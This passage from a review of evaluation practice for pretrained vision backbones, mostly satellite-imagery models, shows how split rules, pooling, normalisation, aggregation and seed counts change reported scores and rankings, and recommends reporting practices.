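These choices often change how results from two papers compare, but less often change the order of models within one carefully controlled test. The best measurements come from satellite imagery, where many groups have pretrained backbones and tested them in different ways. *Analemma* (López-Cifuentes, Martínez-Ferrer and Bravo Pérez-Villar, 2026) introduces a benchmark of six datasets and seven tasks, such as mapping crops and estimating forest biomass. The backbones receive observations from a whole growing season or year instead of a single image. The paper freezes each backbone, trains the same small heads on its features, and repeats every run with three random seeds.

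### Three choices that papers left open

To compare their results with published ones, they had to reconstruct earlier tests, and found three choices that neither the papers nor the released code settled. They varied one at a time and kept everything else fixed. The table shows the effects in points of mIoU:

| Choice | Change for TESSERA v1 | Range across models | Gap between the top two models |
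|---|---|---|---|
| How to divide a crop map into training and test areas | 18.6 | 7.2 to 23.5 | 2.8 |
| Whether to pool pixels or average over images | 14.8 | −2.5 to 15.6 | 1.5 |
| Two common settings for training the head | 7.6 | −0.2 to 12.4 | 0.6 |

TESSERA is a family of three backbones that turn a year of observations of each 10 m pixel into features. In the first row, one rule divides the map into strips and keeps one strip for testing. The other assigns individual fields to training or testing, so the same image patch can contain both training and test fields, and the largest fields end up in the test set. Every model scores higher under the field rule, and the mIoU of Presto, a small backbone, rises from 31.2% to 54.7%.

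TESSERA v2-M scores 53.4% under the strip rule. If one paper tested Presto with fields and another tested TESSERA v2-M with strips, Presto would appear slightly better, although it scores 22 points lower when both use strips.

Within a single test, such a large shift may hardly matter. If model A leads model B by $d$ points and a new rule adds $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ to their scores, the new lead is

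$$d+\Delta_A-\Delta_B .$$

A choice can reverse the order of two models only if it shifts their scores by different amounts. Switching from strips to fields reverses the order of 3 of the 45 pairs among ten models. Pooling pixels adds 14.8 points to TESSERA v1 and 15.6 to TESSERA v2-M, so v2-M leads either way, by 0.7 points without pooling and 1.5 with it. Changing the head settings affects these two models less equally, increasing v2-M's lead from 1.0 to 5.8 points.

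There is also no fixed correction for these choices. With all the training labels, pooling raises TESSERA's score by about 15 points, but with 1% of the labels it lowers the scores of all twelve models tested.

### Pretrained or trained from scratch?

*Analemma* combines the tasks by min-max scaling and gives each dataset equal weight. The three TESSERA versions rank highest, scoring about 0.93, and another pretrained backbone, OlmoEarth v1.3-Base, follows with 0.855. A head trained directly on monthly averages of the satellite data, with no pretraining, ranks next. Its scores on two groups of datasets imply a total of about 0.79.

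The abstract lists OlmoEarth v1.3-Base as the only exception to this model's lead over pretrained models, but TESSERA also ranks above this model in the full ranking. The ranking also omits several backbones, including AlphaEarth and Presto, that lack results on some datasets.

The total hides how much the comparison between OlmoEarth v1.3-Base and the model trained from scratch depends on the number of labels:

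| Task | OlmoEarth, fewest labels | From scratch, fewest labels | OlmoEarth, most labels | From scratch, most labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree types, F1 | 49.1% | 38.7% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| Austrian crops, single pixels, F1 | 38.6% | 60.3% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Austrian crops, mIoU | 23.7% | 16.4% | 49.2% | 46.9% |
| French crops, mIoU | 24.7% | 22.1% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| South Sudanese crops, mIoU | 42.0% | 41.3% | 58.7% | 61.5% |
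| Biomass error, t/ha | 32.7 | 35.8 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Canopy height error, m | 31.4 | 35.7 | 13.8 | 14.9 |

The pretrained backbone is better on six of the seven tasks when there are few labels, but on only three when there are many. Someone with plenty of labelled crop maps could reasonably choose the model without pretraining, which also needs about 300 times less computation to run.

The large gap on single Austrian pixels arises because OlmoEarth combines neighbouring pixels, but the data for that task include only one pixel in every hundred, so neighbouring samples are 100 m apart. On the full-resolution version of the same crop map, OlmoEarth is ahead.

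### Score and mean rank

*Analemma* also reports mean ranks. They make little difference to the broad order, but they help to separate the three versions of TESSERA. The last column below ranks them only against one another, with the same weighting of datasets as the score:

| Version | Score, six datasets | Score, four datasets not released with TESSERA | Score, the other two | Mean rank among the three |
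|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.873 | 1.92 |
| v1.1 | 0.931 | 0.970 | 0.854 | 2.42 |
| v2-M | 0.932 | 0.964 | 0.867 | 1.67 |

The overall scores are nearly equal, but v2-M has the best mean rank and v1.1 the worst. The versions also rank in opposite orders on the two groups of datasets.

Version 1.1 leads on the four datasets only because of the South Sudan crop map. Without it, v2-M would lead by 0.995 to 0.976. The South Sudan dataset has only 67 test images, and v2-M's score on it with 10% of the labels has a standard deviation of 11 points across seeds. The evidence that TESSERA is the best family here is much stronger than the evidence for any one version, since all three versions beat every other ranked model on both groups of datasets.

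That evidence is also limited because TESSERA's own evaluation already included five of the six datasets, and four of the seven tasks involve mapping crops, which benefits backbones that capture seasonal changes in plants.

### The same model in different papers

Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, looked for disagreements in the published record. They extracted results from 152 papers on pretrained models for satellite and aerial images and grouped those that described the same model, benchmark, metric and type of test. At least two papers reported a result for 252 of these combinations:

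| Difference between highest and lowest reported score | Combinations |
|---|---|
| at least 5 points | 47 |
| at least 10 points | 18 |
| more than 20 points | 6 |

López-Cifuentes and colleagues cite this audit as finding 46 disagreements of at least 10 points, but the audit found 18.

One of the largest disagreements concerns CROMA, a backbone for satellite images. Two papers report its mIoU on a dataset of cashew plantations as 30.1% and 62.2%. One paper used a decoder called UPerNet, but Corley and colleagues could not tell whether the other details matched. They suggest that papers may have used different splits, image bands or ways of preparing the data. The experiments in *Analemma* show that such choices can produce differences of 10 or 20 points, but not that they caused the gap between these two scores.

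Most results agree closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points. But papers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers, so two identical scores may come from a single experiment and don't necessarily confirm each other.

Broad comparisons are also difficult because the papers test on different data. Corley and colleagues counted 401 benchmarks, and 35% of the papers with usable benchmark data used none of the ten most common.

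### How images enter the backbone

Even when a backbone is frozen, an evaluator must make decisions about its input and output. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) varied these decisions while testing 100 backbones with the same software. One decision is input normalization, which rescales pixel values, not scores, before they enter the network. The evaluator can use the averages and spreads from either the backbone's pretraining data or the new dataset.

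Another choice is how to pool the features. A transformer produces features for each patch of an image, and often an extra set, called the class token, for the image as a whole. A classification head can use the class token or the mean of the patch features. The head may be linear, or may give each image the most common label among its five nearest neighbours in the training data.

| Choice | Mean change in score | Range across models and datasets |
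|---|---|---|
| Pretraining values instead of dataset values for input normalization | +1.8 | −14.7 to +37.5 |
| Class token instead of mean, linear head | −0.6 | −7.3 to +3.5 |
| Class token instead of mean, nearest neighbours | +4.4 | −1.6 to +21.1 |
| Linear head instead of nearest neighbours | +15.3 | −4.3 to +37.0 |

The average scores of the five highest-ranked backbones differ by only 1.2 points. On a dataset of aerial scenes, a version of the backbone SatlasNet scores 80.4% when its inputs are normalized with its pretraining values, but 59.4% when they are normalized with the dataset's values. The wrong normalization therefore makes the pretrained network look barely better than random image filters, which score 57.1%.

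Lehmann and colleagues do not measure how much input normalization or pooling changes the order of the backbones as a whole. For the choice between a linear head and nearest neighbours, they report a Kendall's τ of 0.60, so about 80% of pairs keep their order. Seven backbones are in the top ten with both. The best backbone still depends on the setup, as these average ranks show:

| Backbone | Colour images, linear head | Colour images, nearest neighbours | All image bands, linear head |
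|---|---|---|---|
| DOFA large | 3.8 | 9.5 | 17.5 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 33.2 |
| DEO Swin | 4.9 | 3.7 | not ranked |
| Panopticon | 13.1 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| OlmoEarth v1.3 base | 51.7 | 41.8 | 3.8 |

The first two columns cover 100 backbones and six datasets, and the last covers 85 backbones and four datasets. The difference in datasets could explain some of the changes in rank, but hardly OlmoEarth's rise from the middle of the table to the top. OlmoEarth's pretraining used many bands outside visible light, so a test with ordinary colour images leaves out much of the information it can use. The results of such a test are a fair guide for someone who only has colour images but are misleading for someone with full satellite data.

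The averaging method also affects which backbone comes first. With colour images and a linear head, DOFA large has the best mean rank, but DINOv3 ViT-L/16 has the highest mean score, 76.8 to 76.5. Five backbones each come first on at least one of the six datasets.

### One backbone trained for several tasks

The satellite studies compare different backbones on the same tasks. *Foundation4D* instead measures how the choice of training tasks affects one design. NVIDIA trained the driving model on all seven combinations of detection, occupancy and geometry, which includes depth and the car's own movement:

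| Training tasks | Detection mAP | Occupancy mIoU | Relative depth error | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40.94% | | | |
| Occupancy | | 11.00% | | |
| Geometry | | | 0.123 | 5.00 cm |
| Detection and occupancy | 41.64% | 10.49% | | |
| Detection and geometry | 41.30% | | 0.127 | 4.38 cm |
| Occupancy and geometry | | 11.82% | 0.124 | 4.72 cm |
| All three | 42.14% | 11.53% | 0.127 | 4.55 cm |

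Relative depth error is the average error as a share of the true distance. Each column can be read on its own. Detection scores highest with all three tasks, 1.2 points above detection alone. Adding geometry gives the best occupancy score, an increase of 0.82 points, or 7.5%. Depth is most accurate when geometry is the only task.

Some comparisons between rows need no weights either. Adding geometry to detection and occupancy improves both scores, so there is no trade-off. Adding detection to occupancy and geometry slightly worsens occupancy and depth but improves the trajectory, so whether it helps depends on what the model is for.

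A single total would oversimplify the choice between joint and separate training, because the same results can show a modest benefit from joint training or none, depending on the formula. Compared with three separate models, the joint model improves detection by 2.9% and occupancy by 4.8% but increases depth error by 3.3%, for an average relative gain of 1.5%. If we count errors instead of successes, detection error falls by 2.0% and occupancy error by only 0.6%, and the average becomes a loss of 0.2%. Rounding in the depth figures alone could account for a loss that small.

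The table gives one result per combination and no spread across seeds, so small differences may be due to chance. Detection scores higher in all three combinations with another task than it does alone, but if the tasks had no effect, detection alone would come last of the four a quarter of the time. Both occupancy models trained with geometry also beat both trained without it, which would happen by chance one time in six.

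The training data also differ slightly. The occupancy-only model was trained without one dataset, which has no occupancy labels, so some of the gain from adding geometry could come from training on more driving footage.

### Uncertainty in the total

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ask how certain an average over many tasks is. They use the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which tests pretrained vision models on 19 tasks, with 1,000 labelled images for adapting to each. Their main method is the bootstrap:

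1. For each task, draw a new test set of the original size from the existing test items, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate each model's accuracy on the new test sets and average it over the tasks.
3. Repeat many times, and use the spread of the averages as a measure of uncertainty.

The published leaderboard has accuracies but not individual answers, so Longjohn and colleagues simulated answers that match the accuracies. Three of the sixteen models show how the results depend on the aggregate:

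| Model | Mean accuracy | Mean after rescaling each task | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-Rotation-100% | 68.0% | 88.4% | 3.8 |
| Sup-Exemplar-100% | 67.6% | 89.5% | 3.9 |
| Rotation | 60.4% | 77.6% | 4.9 |

Rescaling reverses the order of the first two models, Sup-Rotation and Sup-Exemplar, but neither order is well established. The 95% interval for the difference in mean accuracy (Sup-Rotation minus Sup-Exemplar) is −0.1 to 0.8 points before rescaling and −2.1 to 0.0 after.

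The difference is larger for Rotation, which is sixth by mean accuracy, more than seven points behind the leader, but third by mean rank. It does especially well on VTAB's structured tasks, such as estimating an object's distance or orientation, and becomes the best model if those tasks get most of the weight. Someone choosing a backbone for depth estimation could miss it by looking only at the overall average.

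Two models usually find some of the same images difficult, and this makes their difference more certain than their separate scores suggest. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are their average scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_A-S_B)=\mathrm{Var}(S_A)+\mathrm{Var}(S_B)-2\rho\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(S_A)\,\mathrm{Var}(S_B)} .$$

If two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference is about 70% of what it would be if they were independent. Simulated answers lose this correlation, so with the real answers, the interval for mean accuracy might be narrow enough to put Sup-Rotation ahead.

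For the same reason, overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. In *geo-eval-harness*, the 95% intervals of two top-ten backbones overlap on a single dataset 73% of the time, but Lehmann and colleagues caution that some of these differences could still be statistically clear in a paired test.

The bootstrap also leaves out variation between training runs and, like the resampling in *nnFoundation*, uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

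### Reporting practices

These studies support publishing each task's native scores next to any total. Readers can then apply their own weights, or notice that a backbone such as Rotation suits their purpose. Reporting at least two aggregates, such as a mean score and a mean rank, shows whether the ranking of backbones depends on how the scores are combined. Benchmarks that rescale their scores should also fix the reference points, as *GEO-Bench-2* and *Analemma* do.

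Baselines show how much of a score comes from the backbone. With all the labels, TESSERA v2-M reaches an F1 score of 76.0% on tree types. A model trained from scratch reaches 37.1% with images from one date and 69.5% with monthly averages, so most of the difference between 37.1% and 76.0% comes from having data for the whole year. With 1% of the labels, pretraining has a much clearer advantage over training from scratch, at 61.1% to 38.7%.

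Running several seeds matters most when training data are scarce. When *Analemma* trains on 1% of its canopy-height data, only three image patches remain. MOSAIKS, a baseline made of random filters, then has the lowest error, at 30.8 m with a standard deviation of 8.6 m. With only one run per model, this could have looked like a success for random filters.

Corley and colleagues recommend doing at least three complete runs where feasible and clearly stating when a result comes from only one. They also ask researchers to mark each baseline as copied or rerun. Publishing individual predictions would let others compare two models on the same test items.

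A written description of the test is often not enough to reproduce a score. López-Cifuentes and colleagues recommend releasing the exact list of training and test items, the full training script for each head, and the metric as code. Where they had the published features and a complete description of the test, their F1 scores for TESSERA and AlphaEarth were within 1.1 points of the originals at all eight label ratios. For Presto, one score still differed by 6 points, and they could not explain why.

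A reproducible test can also be unsuitable for a particular use. Corley and colleagues warn that placing training and test locations close together can inflate accuracy, as the finer grid in *CityRep* did. Everyone who runs such a test will get the same inflated score.
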